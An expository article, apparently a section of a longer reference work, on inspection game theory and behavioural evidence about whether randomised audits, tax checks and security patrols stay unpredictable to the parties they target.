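# Whether Randomised Audit and Inspection Selection Stays Unpredictable to the Audited Party

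## What it means for an audit selection to be unpredictable

In a randomised audit or inspection, the body doing the checking chooses the target or date at random. Tax authorities audit only some returns, transit companies put ticket inspectors on some trains, and health departments visit restaurants without notice. Most of these bodies have far fewer inspectors than things to inspect. Random selection lets a few inspections have the effect of many, because a restaurant that cannot tell which day the inspector will come has to keep its kitchen clean every day.

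The scheme fails if the restaurant can tell when an inspection is coming. Chen and Dillender, in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes responded strongly to an inspection on several core measures, but that nearly all of the responses dropped away as soon as it was over. A firm that knows when to expect inspectors can improve for each visit and lapse in between. The *audited party* is the firm, person or developer that an inspector may visit, and that would gain by knowing when or where. The *selector* is whoever or whatever picks the target or date, and may be an official, a language model or a device. Whether a selection is predictable depends on what the audited party can work out about the selector, which is a separate question from whether the selection was random.

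### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when it first arose in the verification of arms control treaties. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field that grew out of that work. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) defines an inspection game as a model of an inspector with limited resources who verifies that another party keeps to its legal obligations, when that party has an incentive to break them. Researchers have also applied such games to tax auditing, fare evasion, pollution and homeland security.

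The simplest version has one audited party and one decision. Set the payoff from complying at zero. A violation that nobody detects is worth *g* to the audited party, and a violation that an inspector catches costs it *F*. If the chance of inspection is *p*, and an inspection always finds the violation, then violating has an expected payoff of

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*.

This is zero or less when *p* is at least *g*/(*g* + *F*), which is the threshold for deterrence. With *g* = 1 and *F* = 4, the threshold is 0.2. A larger penalty lowers it and a larger temptation raises it.

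Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state under a disarmament treaty, and a version of it for passengers on Munich's public transport. A passenger who dodges a fare *f* saves *f* if no inspector checks the ride, but otherwise pays a fine *b* in place of the fare and so loses *b* − *f*. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of *f*/*b*. For example, if the fare were 3 euros and the fine 60, the company would have to check one ride in twenty.

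Inspectors also miss violations. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, therefore writes the expected cost of a violation as its cost if detected, multiplied by the probability that an inspection takes place and detects it. If inspectors overlook one violation in five, a party with a threshold of 0.2 must face an inspection probability of 0.25 to reach it.

At exactly the threshold, the audited party is indifferent between complying and violating. Avenhaus shows that if the inspector credibly announces its strategy beforehand, the audited party still complies in equilibrium, intuitively because the inspector could always make compliance the better choice by inspecting slightly more. A cautious regulator would inspect slightly above the threshold anyway, since its estimates of *g* and *F* are unlikely to be exact.

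No single action always works for the inspector in this game. If it always inspects, the audited party complies and the inspections are wasted effort. If it then stops, the audited party violates, and the inspector would rather have inspected. Von Stengel calls this a circular preference structure. The solution is a *mixed strategy*, in which the inspector chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. The audited party may know those probabilities, but the result of the draw must stay hidden. In the version of the game called inspector leadership, the inspector openly commits to the probabilities and does better as a result.

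### Ten sites and two inspections

Suppose a regulator oversees ten sites, each with *g* = 1 and *F* = 4, and can carry out two inspections a year. If it draws two of the ten with equal chances, each site has a 0.2 probability of being inspected. Every site is then indifferent between complying and violating, so deterrence just holds.

Now suppose that five of the sites face 0.35 and the other five 0.05, perhaps because the first five are close to the regulator's office. The regulator still makes two inspections a year (5 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.05 = 2), the average probability is still 0.2, and its annual statistics on coverage look the same. But if the audited parties can tell which group they are in, a site in the neglected group expects

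0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75

from violating. All five violate. The sites near the office would lose 0.75 on average by violating, so they comply, but they would have complied at 0.2 too, and the additional visits to them achieve nothing.

Deterrence therefore depends on the probability as each audited party sees it, not on the average. A skew does no harm while nobody outside the regulator can detect it, because a site with no idea which group it belongs to still estimates its chance of a visit at 0.2. This protection is weak, because a site can learn about its group from its own visits. Suppose a site knows that the regulator favours half of the sites but not which half, and that the draws in different years are independent. A single year without a visit lowers the site's estimate to about 0.17, which is below the threshold. After five such years the estimate is about 0.09,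 and a violation is worth roughly 0.55.

The example also depends on two inspections being just enough to deter every site. With only one, an even draw gives each site a 0.1 chance of inspection and deters none of them. If the regulator openly limited the draw to five sites, each of those would face a 0.2 chance, which would deter all five. Unpredictability therefore does not mean equal odds, though equal odds are a sensible default when the stakes are equal and there are enough inspections to deter every site.

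### Random, risk-based and unannounced selection

Regulators often deliberately make some parties more likely to be selected than others. Under *random selection*, every party in a pool has the same chance. A regulator using *risk-based selection* decides who gets more attention based on what it knows about the parties. Los Angeles County, which Makofske studied, classifies food businesses as low, moderate or high risk by the kind of food they serve. A drug store with packaged snacks is low risk, and a sushi restaurant is high risk. Each business gets between one and three inspections a year, with more for higher-risk categories.

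Unequal inspection odds are sound in the game if they reflect what each site stands to gain and lose by violating. If five of the ten sites gain 3 by violating and lose 7 if caught, while the other five gain 1 and lose 9, the inspection probabilities needed to deter them become 0.3 and 0.1. Two inspections at those odds deter all ten sites, whereas the even draw at 0.2 would fail at the five riskier ones. Avenhaus reports a similar result from arms control, that inspection effort should be higher where illegal action is more profitable, though the illegal actions that do occur are also concentrated there.

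Risk scoring makes selection predictable when it replaces the random draw. If a regulator ranks its ten sites by score and visits the top two, nothing is left to chance, and any site that can compute its own score knows whether it will be visited. The regulator can avoid this by using the scores to set each site's odds and then drawing the sites at random.

*Unannounced* and *unpredictable* are just as easy to confuse. An inspection is unannounced if the audited party gets no notice, and unpredictable if the party cannot use what it observes to predict the inspection any better than the selector's intended odds allow. Federal law in the United States requires unannounced inspections of nursing homes at least every 15 months and about once a year on average, so a home inspected last month can infer that another inspection is unlikely soon. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi,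 Olenski and Shi (2026) plotted inspection records from nine regulatory settings, including mines, public housing and tobacco manufacturers. In all nine, the time since the last inspection was highly informative about whether the next was imminent.

The *hazard rate* is the chance of an inspection in the next period given the time since the last one. It can vary widely even when the selection is fair. Suppose a regulator inspects each site once a calendar year, in a month drawn by lot. In January the hazard is 1/12. For a site that has not been visited by the start of July it is 1/6, and a site still unvisited at the start of December is certain to be inspected that month. A site visited in March faces no further inspection until the new year. Sites can therefore time their violations. If the regulator instead drew afresh every month, with a 1/12 chance of inspection each time, it would be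 running a *constant-hazard schedule*, and a site could not use the time since its last visit to predict the next one.

Von Stengel's model has the same feature. The audited party can count the inspector's visits, and under inspector leadership it acts legally while inspections remain. After the last inspection, it violates in every remaining period, up to its intended number of violations.

### Where predictability enters

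A selection can become predictable when the selector chooses the probabilities, when it makes the draw, or when somebody carries out the inspection. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), an experimental study of whether language models can randomise, separates the first two stages, choosing a mixed strategy and implementing it, and tests them with different tasks. Inspections add the third stage because an inspector has to travel to a place where people may see her.

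Choosing the probabilities is hard because the right odds depend on the other side's stakes. The Munich threshold *f*/*b* includes the fare and the fine, which matter to the passenger, but not what a ticket check costs the company. Foster's game has this property too. In asymmetric matching pennies, one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by mismatching, and raising one of the matcher's prizes should change only the mismatcher's odds. A selector that goes by its own payoffs instead, and visits more often where visits are cheap or where a finding would look impressive, ends up with something like the split between 0.35 and 0.05, and those odds remain wrong even if the draw itself is perfectly random.

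A selector that uses a *randomiser*, an external source of random numbers such as dice or a software tool, can make the draw mechanically. A selector without one, such as an official who jots down two site names "at random", has to produce the randomness itself. Foster isolates this ability in a task with no opponent and no prizes. The prompt tells the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. Because the odds are given, a model whose choices depart from them can only have failed at the draw.

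The economist Schelling (1980) wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that randomising protects a player against an adversary's deductions, tell-tale regularities in the player's own behaviour, and inadvertent bias. He added that the machinery of choice, the procedures for recording and communicating the choice, and any preparations that follow from it must all stay out of the adversary's reach. For an inspectorate, that would include the spreadsheet with next month's list and the hotel booking near the plant.

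In Munich, the odds of inspection seem to have been about right, yet some passengers still knew when a check was coming. Avenhaus notes that the actual figures there roughly satisfied *f*/*b*. His model then predicts that fines exactly cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start checking. He also thinks the inspectors made too little allowance for differences in when and how often people travel, which would be a fault in the odds. He presents the whole explanation as speculation. Makofske describes a simpler way that businesses can learn of an inspection in advance. Hotels and food courts house several food businesses under one roof, and when an inspector checks more than one of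 them on the same day, the later ones may already know that she is in the building.

### Salience and focal points

People who try to pick at random in their heads do not treat all options equally. *Salience is* the degree to which an option stands out because of its label, position or cultural meaning, apart from its payoff. The first name on a list, a Monday and the only site with an odd name are all salient. Salience matters for audits because the audited party can usually see the same list as the auditor.

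Schelling's work on coordination shows how much two people can infer from such cues. In one of his examples, a man loses his wife in a department store, and they have not agreed on a place to meet. Each tries to think of a place so obvious that the other will be sure it is obvious to both. Such a place is a *focal point*, an option that stands out so much that people who cannot communicate expect each other to choose it.

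He then put a series of puzzles to what he called an unscientific sample, about forty people for most questions. Asked to name heads or tails and win if their partner named the same, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Given the numbers 7, 100, 13, 26, 99 and 555, 37 of 41 people chose one of the first three. In a grid of sixteen squares, 24 of 41 ticked the one in the upper left corner. Told to meet a stranger in New York City with no place arranged, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and virtually everyone picked noon out of the 1,440 minutes in a day.

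Schelling thought that a focal point must be prominent and in some way unique. His respondents chose the crossroads on a map with many houses and one crossroads, and most of them chose the house on a map with many crossroads and one house. He also thought that prominence varies with the time, the place and the people, and he suspected that so many people chose Grand Central because he had asked in New Haven, Connecticut.

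His percentages show that strangers share a sense of what stands out, sometimes strongly enough to pick the same minute of the day. They are not forecasts of how inspectors behave, because his respondents wanted their choices to be guessed and a selector does not. It is unclear how much of this agreement remains when the person choosing is trying to avoid discovery.

### Measuring how much an opponent can learn

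Two measures help show how predictable a selection is. *Guess probability* is the chance that the best-informed single guess about the selection is right. *Exploitability* is how much an opponent gains, above its equilibrium payoff, by learning the selector's habits.

*Fatal Attraction* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) reanalyses an experiment in which hiders put a prize in one of four boxes and seekers opened one. If the hiders had chosen at random, seekers would have found the prize 25 percent of the time, but 40 percent of the hiders used the same box. A seeker who knew this would open that box and be right 40 percent of the time, so the guess probability is 0.40 and the exploitability is 0.15 of a prize. The actual seekers, who did not have these figures, could expect to find the prize 32 percent of the time. Exploitability is therefore the most an opponent can expect to gain, and how much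 of it they do gain depends on what they know.

Guess probability alone can mislead for audits, because a seeker wants to know where the prize is, whereas an audited party mostly wants to know where the inspectors will not be. If the selector in the ten-site example never picks one of the sites and spreads its two inspections evenly over the other nine, the best guess at a site on the list is right with probability 2/9, or about 0.22, barely above the 0.20 of a fair draw. The tenth site faces no risk, and if it realises this it can violate for the full gain of 1, compared with zero in equilibrium. A selection can therefore be hard to guess and still leave a party safe from inspection, so the lowest inspection probability that any audited party can identify is a better guide to deterrence than the highest.

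### Four views

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how foreseeable audit selections are and how much that matters. Models like von Stengel's imply that a selector need only commit to a random draw at the right odds, and can publish those odds. Crawford and Iriberri's work on people and Foster's on language models supports a more pessimistic view, that selectors who choose without a randomiser are predictable because they are influenced by labels and positions that their opponents also notice. The records that Gandhi and colleagues collected suggest that if visits have to take place at regular intervals, audited parties can anticipate them however the regulator picks the date. Some inspections arguably ought to be predictable, because irregular visits can leave a regulator with older information about the parties it oversees. The theoretical work that Gandhi and colleagues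 cite does not settle in general whether that drawback outweighs the gain in deterrence.

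## The case that a random draw is enough

Game theorists who model inspections argue that a regulator can publish the odds of selection, so long as nobody learns the result of a draw before the inspector arrives. The argument comes from the theory of zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It does not depend on the audited party being naive or badly informed.

### Why knowing the odds does not help

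Suppose a company runs a harbour site and an inland site, and a regulator can visit only one this year. The company intends to break the rules at one site. An undetected violation is worth 3 to the company at the harbour and 1 inland, and a detected violation is worth nothing. The company's gain is the regulator's loss. If the regulator visits the harbour with probability *p*, the company can expect 3(1 − *p*) from violating at the harbour and *p* from violating inland.

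The two sites are worth the same to the company, 0.75 each, when *p* is 3/4. At any other *p*, one of them is worth more. The regulator therefore limits the company's gain the most by using probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, a strategy called *minimax*. Even if the regulator published these probabilities, the company could do no better than pick a site blindly.

A company that always learned the result of the draw in advance, however, would violate at whichever site the inspector was not visiting. It would gain 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5 on average, twice as much as before. But the regulator would do just as badly if it chose the site by tossing a fair coin in perfect secrecy, because the company would then violate at the harbour every time and gain 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 on average.

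Most inspection games are not zero-sum. A detected violation is usually bad for both sides, since the audited party pays a penalty and the inspection regime has failed to prevent the offence. Von Stengel shows that part of the guarantee still holds, because the inspector's equilibrium odds keep the audited party to the lowest payoff the inspector can impose. But those odds also leave the party indifferent between complying and violating, and the inspector now has a stake in which it chooses.

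### Spreading a few inspections over time

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, applied this reasoning to inspections over a fixed span of time. His examples were an agreement limiting military production and a nuclear test ban under which inspectors would investigate some of a series of seismic events. In his game, the time is divided into periods, and the inspector has fewer inspections than periods. The audited party violates the agreement at most once and can count the inspections.

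The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. A detected violation is worth 1 to the inspector, an undetected one costs her 1, and compliance throughout is worth 0. The audited party's payoffs are the reverse. It helps to start from the second period. If the inspector used her inspection in period one, the party can violate in period two without risk, and will. If she still has it, she will use it in period two and the party will comply. The choices in period one therefore lead to these payoffs for the inspector:

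| | Party complies in period one | Party violates in period one |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in period one | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

If the inspector visits in period one with probability *p*, her expected payoff is −*p* when the party complies at first and *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 when it violates at once. Setting the two equal gives *p* = 1/3, and the party's expected gain is then 1/3 either way. The same calculation for the party gives a probability of 1/3 that it violates in period one. The inspector saves her visit for period two more often than not, because after an early visit the party knows it can violate in period two without being caught.

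The party gains only because it can see that early visit. If it could not tell whether the inspector had come, she could choose the period by tossing a coin, and a violation in either period would gain the party nothing on average. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) solves the two-period game for general payoffs. If the party gains *g* from an undetected violation and loses *F* from a detected one, the inspector visits in period one with probability *g*/(2*g* + *F*), and the party's expected gain is *g*²/(2*g* + *F*). With *g* = 1 and *F* = 4, the probability and the expected gain are both 1/6. The gain shrinks as the penalty grows but never reaches zero, so no finite penalty fully deters a party that can wait to see whether the inspector has used her only visit.

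Von Stengel gives the solution for any number of periods. With a single inspection and a penalty of *b* times the gain, every period but the last has the same chance of a visit, and the last has 1 + *b* times that chance. Over twelve months with a penalty equal to the gain, each month from January to November has a 1/13 chance and December has a 2/13 chance. If detection ends the game with no further penalty, the solution for any number of inspections is a lottery in which every set of that many months is equally likely.

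For *n* periods and *m* inspections, a party that plans one violation worth 1 can expect to gain

C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0)*b*^*m* + C(*n*, 1)*b*^(*m* − 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)],

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* periods out of *n*. In the twelve-month example, this is 0.85 with one inspection, 0.55 with three and 0.18 with six. No schedule does better against a party that counts visits, but with one inspection a year the best schedule still leaves the party most of its gain. Randomising makes good use of scarce inspections and cannot replace the missing ones.

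The inspector can set her odds for each period from the number of periods and inspections that remain. She does not need to know how many violations the party plans or has already got away with, so she can choose the correct odds without knowing what happened in the periods she skipped. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward.

### What commitment adds

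Announcing her odds makes no difference to the inspector in the zero-sum version, but Maschler showed in the 1960s that it makes a large difference in the more realistic version. Suppose the inspector now loses 0.5 from a detected violation and still loses 1 from an undetected one, while the party's payoffs stay the same. Without an announcement, she still visits in period one with probability 1/3. The party violates in period one with probability 2/3, which makes her indifferent between visiting and waiting, and her expected loss is 2/3.

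If the inspector instead commits to the same 1/3 chance of inspecting in period one, the party complies in that period and violates in period two only if she has already used her inspection. That happens a third of the time, so her expected loss halves to 1/3, while the party's expected gain stays at 1/3.

The inspector must be unable to back out of her commitment. Once she expects the party to comply in period one, she would rather save her inspection for period two, and a party that foresaw this would violate in period one. Von Stengel therefore makes the inspection depend on a roulette wheel or another device with verifiable odds. A public random seed could serve the same purpose.

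Avenhaus and colleagues conclude in their survey that leadership of this kind applies naturally to inspection games. It also suits the purpose of inspection schemes, since Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the ideal scheme as one that induces legal behaviour. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extend the idea to inspections that can raise false alarms and find that, under reasonable assumptions, a party that has been told the procedures still complies.

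### Tax audits without commitment

Tax authorities find it harder to commit, because they see each return before they decide whether to audit it. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) models a US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that cannot commit to an audit policy in advance. Some taxpayers report honestly whatever the incentives, and the rest cheat when it pays. Incomes are either high or low, so only people with high incomes can under-report. The IRS decides whether to audit each return that reports a low income, and tries to maximise revenue after audit costs.

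As in the basic inspection game, the equilibrium is mixed. When taxpayers are indifferent to risk, the IRS audits a return reporting low income with probability *T*/(*T* + *F*), where *T* is the tax a cheat saves and *F* is the fine. This is the deterrence threshold *g*/(*g* + *F*) with *T* in place of *g*. If the tax at stake is 10 and the fine is 40, the IRS audits a fifth of these returns.

The probability that a strategic taxpayer with a high income cheats is

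(1 − *q*)*c* / [*sq*(*T* + *F* − *c*)],

where *q* is the share of people with high incomes, *s* the share of strategic taxpayers and *c* the cost of an audit. If *q* and *s* are both one half and an audit costs 5, this comes to 22 percent. If the cost of an audit rises to 10, it comes to 50 percent, while the IRS still audits a fifth of low-income returns. Anyone who looked only at the audit rate would see no change.

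In this example the IRS would collect slightly more, after audit costs, if it could commit to auditing just over a fifth of low-income returns, because everyone would then report honestly. Graetz and colleagues rule out announcements of such a plan as "empty threats". Once honest returns had come in, every audit would cost money and find nothing, so taxpayers would expect the IRS to stop auditing. The auditor in their model uses the right odds and keeps its draw secret, but some taxpayers still cheat because nothing commits it to its plan once audits cost more than they recover.

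Real agencies can bind themselves to some extent. When the article appeared, the IRS also ran the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, in which it audited a random sample of taxpayers line by line and used the results to decide where to direct other audits. Because these audits produced information even when the taxpayer had reported honestly, the IRS had a reason to keep doing them.

An agency also needs a budget large enough to audit at the required rate. If the IRS in the model cannot audit enough returns to reach the threshold, all strategic taxpayers with high incomes generally cheat. Graetz and colleagues call this result disturbing but think it is largely an artefact of allowing only two income levels. In related work with a continuous range of incomes, where taxpayers choose how much to hide, a tight budget reduced compliance but did not eliminate it.

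### Security schedulers in use

Several security agencies have used software to commit to randomised schedules. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes), which randomised checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols inside the terminals. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes ARMOR as probably the first use of game theory to make operational security recommendations.

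ARMOR models the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which the defender commits to a set of odds and the attacker observes them before choosing a target. It starts from estimates of what each target is worth to each side, with and without police there. The program finds the odds that leave the defender best off after the attacker's best reply, then draws a schedule at random using those odds. The game is Bayesian, meaning the defender may face several types of attacker with different aims and assigns a probability to each.

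Two later systems extended the method. IRIS has scheduled armed marshals on commercial flights for the US Federal Air Marshal Service since 2009. The problem was so large that the algorithms had to be scaled up significantly, according to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016). PROTECT plans randomised patrols for the US Coast Guard at several ports, including Los Angeles, New York and Boston. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) explains that PROTECT's designers grouped nearby targets into patrol areas and then worked out what patrols should do in each. PROTECT was also one of the first deployed systems to drop the assumption that the attacker is perfectly rational.

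It is much less clear how well these systems work. Attacks on airports are so rare that comparing their numbers before and after ARMOR would reveal little. The police seized significantly more firearms and drugs after adopting it, and internal evaluations led them to keep using it for ten years. But the increase could also have come from more checks or more smuggling, and it does not show whether someone watching the checkpoints could have predicted the next one. *Human-Agent Decision-making* concedes that evaluation of ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT could be quite limited, and says field evaluation was a major open challenge before a later project called TRUSTS. It also reports experiments in which defenders did better when their model allowed for adversaries of limited rationality. The record shows that agencies can compute and follow randomised schedules for years, but it contains little direct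 evidence that the schedules deterred anyone.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges legitimate concerns about using the Stackelberg model in every case. It gives an example of a game in which the defender's best odds to commit to are not equilibrium odds when both sides move at once. A defender in such a game would need to know whether the attacker had really learned the odds. Inspectors in von Stengel's game don't need to know this, because their odds are the same either way.

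### What the argument takes for granted

The odds have to fit the audited party's payoffs, which a regulator can only estimate, and the harm from a wrong estimate depends on the game. If the regulator in the two-site example thought the harbour was worth 2 to the company when it was really worth 3, it would visit the harbour with probability 2/3. The company would then gain 1 there on average, instead of the 0.75 it would gain under the correct odds. That loss is tolerable for such a large error, but near a deterrence threshold a small error can do far more damage. If deterring violations takes an inspection probability of 0.2 and the regulator uses 0.19, every site does better by violating.

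The audited party must also learn nothing from the preparations for a visit. Even occasional leaks would help it. If the company with two sites learned one result in five beforehand, its expected gain would rise from 0.75 to 0.90. A regulator cannot fix this by drawing more carefully, because the draw was already sound.

If each year's draw is independent of the last, a company with twenty years of records knows the odds precisely but cannot tell whether it will be selected this year. A fixed number of inspections removes this independence, because each visit changes how many remain. In Dresher's two-period game, the inspector could instead draw afresh in each period with probability 1/2. She would still make one inspection on average, but the party's expected gain would fall from 1/3 to zero. However, she would make two inspections a quarter of the time and none another quarter of the time.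 Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspection instead of a fixed number, with a public device to make the draws.

Finally, the draw has to be random. The best evidence that people can learn to choose randomly without a randomiser comes from professional sport. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) examined where leading tennis players aimed their serves. A server who mixes at equilibrium odds should win equally often on both sides, since otherwise the server would gain by using the better side more. The win rates were close enough to equal to fit the theory. *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous* (Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose, 2002) found that penalty kicks in French and Italian football also fitted equilibrium play. *Professionals Play Minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) studied more than 1,400 penalties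 and found equal success rates and no sign that players' choices depended on their earlier ones.

The tennis players, however, switched sides more often than independent draws would have, which an alert opponent could in principle have exploited. Equal win rates are also a fairly weak test, because moderate departures from the right odds are hard to detect with so few serves or kicks per player.

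It is also unclear whether people who learn to choose unpredictably in one task can do so in others. *Experientia Docet* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2008) found that Spanish soccer players played close to equilibrium in laboratory games, but *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (Levitt, List and Reiley, 2010) found that American soccer players and professional poker and bridge players did not. Inspectors have less chance to learn the skill because they get less feedback. A penalty taker sees immediately whether the goalkeeper guessed right, but an inspector who finds a clean kitchen seldom learns whether the owner expected the visit.

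## The case that people give their choices away

A regulator can safely publish its odds only if the draw is random. Behavioural economists have found that when people make such draws in their heads, their choices depend on the labels and positions of the options.

### Picking and coordinating

Schelling's puzzles showed that strangers who want to give the same answer often can, but not how often strangers agree without trying. To find out, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) put the same questions to two groups in *The Nature of Salience*. People in the picking group could give any answer they liked, while people in the coordinating group earned a reward for matching a partner they could not talk to.

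They distinguished three kinds of salience. Under *primary salience*, a person picks an option because it stands out to her. Under *secondary salience*, she picks what she expects to stand out to her partner. Under *Schelling salience*, she looks for a rule that would lead both to the same option if both followed it. Someone asked to name any number might say 7 because it comes to mind. If she wanted to match a stranger, she might say 1, because "take the first" is a rule with only one answer.

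Wolff, in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, tested both picking and coordinating at the University of Konstanz, using four boxes in a row labelled A, B, A and A. Of the 405 students who only had to click on a box, 38 percent chose B, 35 percent the A just after it, 21 percent the first A and 6 percent the last A. Of the 72 who tried to match a partner, 69 percent chose B. On these figures, two people from the picking group would choose the same box 31 percent of the time and two from the coordinating group 52 percent, compared with 25 percent if everyone chose at random.

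The picking group is the better guide to audits, since an official who writes down two site names is not trying to match anybody. An agreement rate of 31 percent is only slightly above chance. But an official who chose as these students did would almost never inspect the site in the last position, so the people running it would have little to fear. Unlike the students, though, an official has a reason to hide the choice and would presumably take more care.

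### Hide-and-seek with four boxes

Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller (1997), in *Naive Strategies in Competitive Games*, gave people that reason. In their game, which Crawford and Iriberri reanalysed, a seeker opened one of four boxes to look for a hider's prize. The boxes were labelled A, B, A and A, and both players knew the labels and their order.

In equilibrium, hiders and seekers each choose every box a quarter of the time. Seekers would open any box that hiders used more often, and hiders would use any box that seekers opened less often. The labels do not affect the payoffs, so they should not change how often either player chooses a box.

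They made a large difference. The table shows the percentages Crawford and Iriberri report for this experiment, along with those from a later German experiment whose data appear in Wolff's *Elicited Salience and Salience-Based Level-k*.

| | First A | B | Central A | Last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Hiders, original experiment (53 people) | 9 | 36 | 40 | 15 |
| Seekers, original experiment (62 people) | 13 | 31 | 45 | 11 |
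| Hiders, German experiment (208 people) | 15 | 29 | 30 | 25 |
| Seekers, German experiment (141 people) | 9 | 22 | 51 | 18 |

Hiders and seekers both chose the central A more often than any other option in both experiments. Hiders therefore most often put the prize where seekers were most likely to look.

An inspector looking for a violation is in the seeker's position, because she succeeds by matching the other side's choice. In the original experiment, a hider who knew the seekers' habits would have used the last box and lost the prize 11 percent of the time, instead of the 25 percent expected if seekers chose at random. Suppose the hidden object were a violation with the same stakes as in the ten-site example, where deterrence requires at least a 0.2 probability of being caught. Opening each of the four boxes with probability 0.25 would deter the violation. But in a box that seekers open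 11 percent of the time, its expected value is 0.89 × 1 − 0.11 × 4 = 0.45, so it would not be deterred.

German seekers opened the first box least often. A hider in Germany who relied on the original figures would have picked the last box, which seekers there opened 18 percent of the time. That was a worse choice than the first box but still better than a random one, and it was below the threshold of 20 percent.

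The pattern holds for more than one arrangement of labels. Rubinstein and his co-authors also moved the B to third place, numbered the boxes from 1 to 4, and replaced the prize with a mine that seekers wanted to avoid. They included the mine because they suspected that seekers did well by imagining what hiders, who moved first, had already done. With a mine, hiders gained from a match and had the advantage, so the order of moves was probably not why seekers had done well with a prize.

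Crawford and Iriberri pooled six such experiments, treating box 3 in the numbered row as the counterpart of the central A and swapping the roles in the mine versions. Across the six, 37 percent of the 624 hiders and 46 percent of the 560 seekers chose the central A. At the pooled frequencies, a seeker would find the prize about 28 percent of the time, a smaller advantage than in the original experiment, where the figure was 32 percent.

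### Level-k reasoning

Rubinstein and his co-authors concluded that their subjects had avoided the ends of the row without thinking strategically. This would explain why the central A was popular, but not why seekers favoured it more than hiders did. Crawford and Iriberri thought such a regular difference between the roles must come from some kind of strategic thinking.

Crawford and Iriberri explained it with *level-k reasoning*, a model in which each player chooses the best response to an opponent who reasons one step less. The chain starts from an imaginary level-0 player who ignores the payoffs and tends to choose whatever stands out. They assumed that B stands out because of its label and the two end boxes because of their position, so the central A stands out least. The level-0 player might, for example, choose each end box with probability 0.30, B with 0.28 and the central A with 0.12.

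A level-1 hider expects a seeker who behaves like this, so she hides in the central A, where the seeker is least likely to look. A level-1 seeker expects the same of the hider and opens one of the end boxes. A level-2 seeker expects a level-1 hider, so she opens the central A. A level-2 hider expects a level-1 seeker to open an end box, so she is equally safe in B or the central A. Each higher level responds to the one below it in the same way, and players who are indifferent between boxes choose among them with equal probability.

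| Level | Estimated share of players | Hider's choice | Seeker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | Central A | Either end |
| 2 | 32% | B or central A | Central A |
| 3 | 24% | B or either end | B or central A |
| 4 | 25% | Either end | B or either end |

All level 1 hiders and half of level 2 hiders then choose the central A, which gives 19 + 16 = 35 percent of hiders. All level 2 seekers and half of level 3 seekers choose it, which gives 32 + 12 = 44 percent of seekers. The pooled data showed 37 and 46 percent. The model therefore produces both the popularity of the central A and its greater popularity among seekers, although it assumes the same starting point and mix of levels for both roles.

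Rival explanations could not easily account for the difference between the roles. Crawford and Iriberri tried an equilibrium model in which seekers enjoy choosing salient boxes and hiders dislike it. It fitted the data very well, but only if the hiders' dislike was nearly twice as strong as the seekers' liking, and they knew of no plausible theory to explain that. Their own model fitted slightly worse than several rivals. But when they estimated each model on one version of the experiment and used it to predict the other five, only one rival had smaller errors.

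They also applied the model to an experiment by O'Neill (1987) with four cards: an ace, a two, a three and a joker. In equilibrium both players choose the joker 40 percent of the time. In the first round, 56 percent of one side and 64 percent of the other chose it. With the shares of each level carried over from the boxes, the level-k model predicted 56 and 51 percent. These predictions are reasonably good given that the shares came from another game, although each side had only 25 players and Crawford and Iriberri could choose the variant that fitted best. In another card-like game with five options, none of the models fitted well.

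If people do reason like this, thinking harder does not make their choices random. A player who moves up a level chooses a different box or pair of boxes, and an opponent one level higher will predict that choice.

### Does the explanation hold up?

Hargreaves Heap, Rojo-Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, tested whether the model carries over to other games. Their subjects played hide-and-seek, coordination games and *divergence games*, which reward players for choosing differently from each other, with the same labels in all three. They argued that because a level-0 player ignores strategy, the model should start from the same level-0 player in each game.

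The coordination game then reveals level 0's favourite option. A level-1 player who wants a match chooses that option, a level-2 player copies level 1, and so on. Most subjects in the coordination games chose the option with the odd label, so that must be level 0's favourite. If so, the odd option should also have been unusually popular, on average, among hiders, seekers and players in the divergence game. They usually chose it too rarely to fit any version of the model with a fixed starting point.

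Crawford (2018), in *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, replied that the test is too strict, because even a naive player can tell whether she wants to match or hide. He also thinks that people in coordination games often use *team reasoning*, in which each player follows the rule that would be best for everyone if everyone followed it. Team reasoning resembles Schelling salience and involves no chain of levels, so choices in a coordination game need not show where a hider's reasoning starts.

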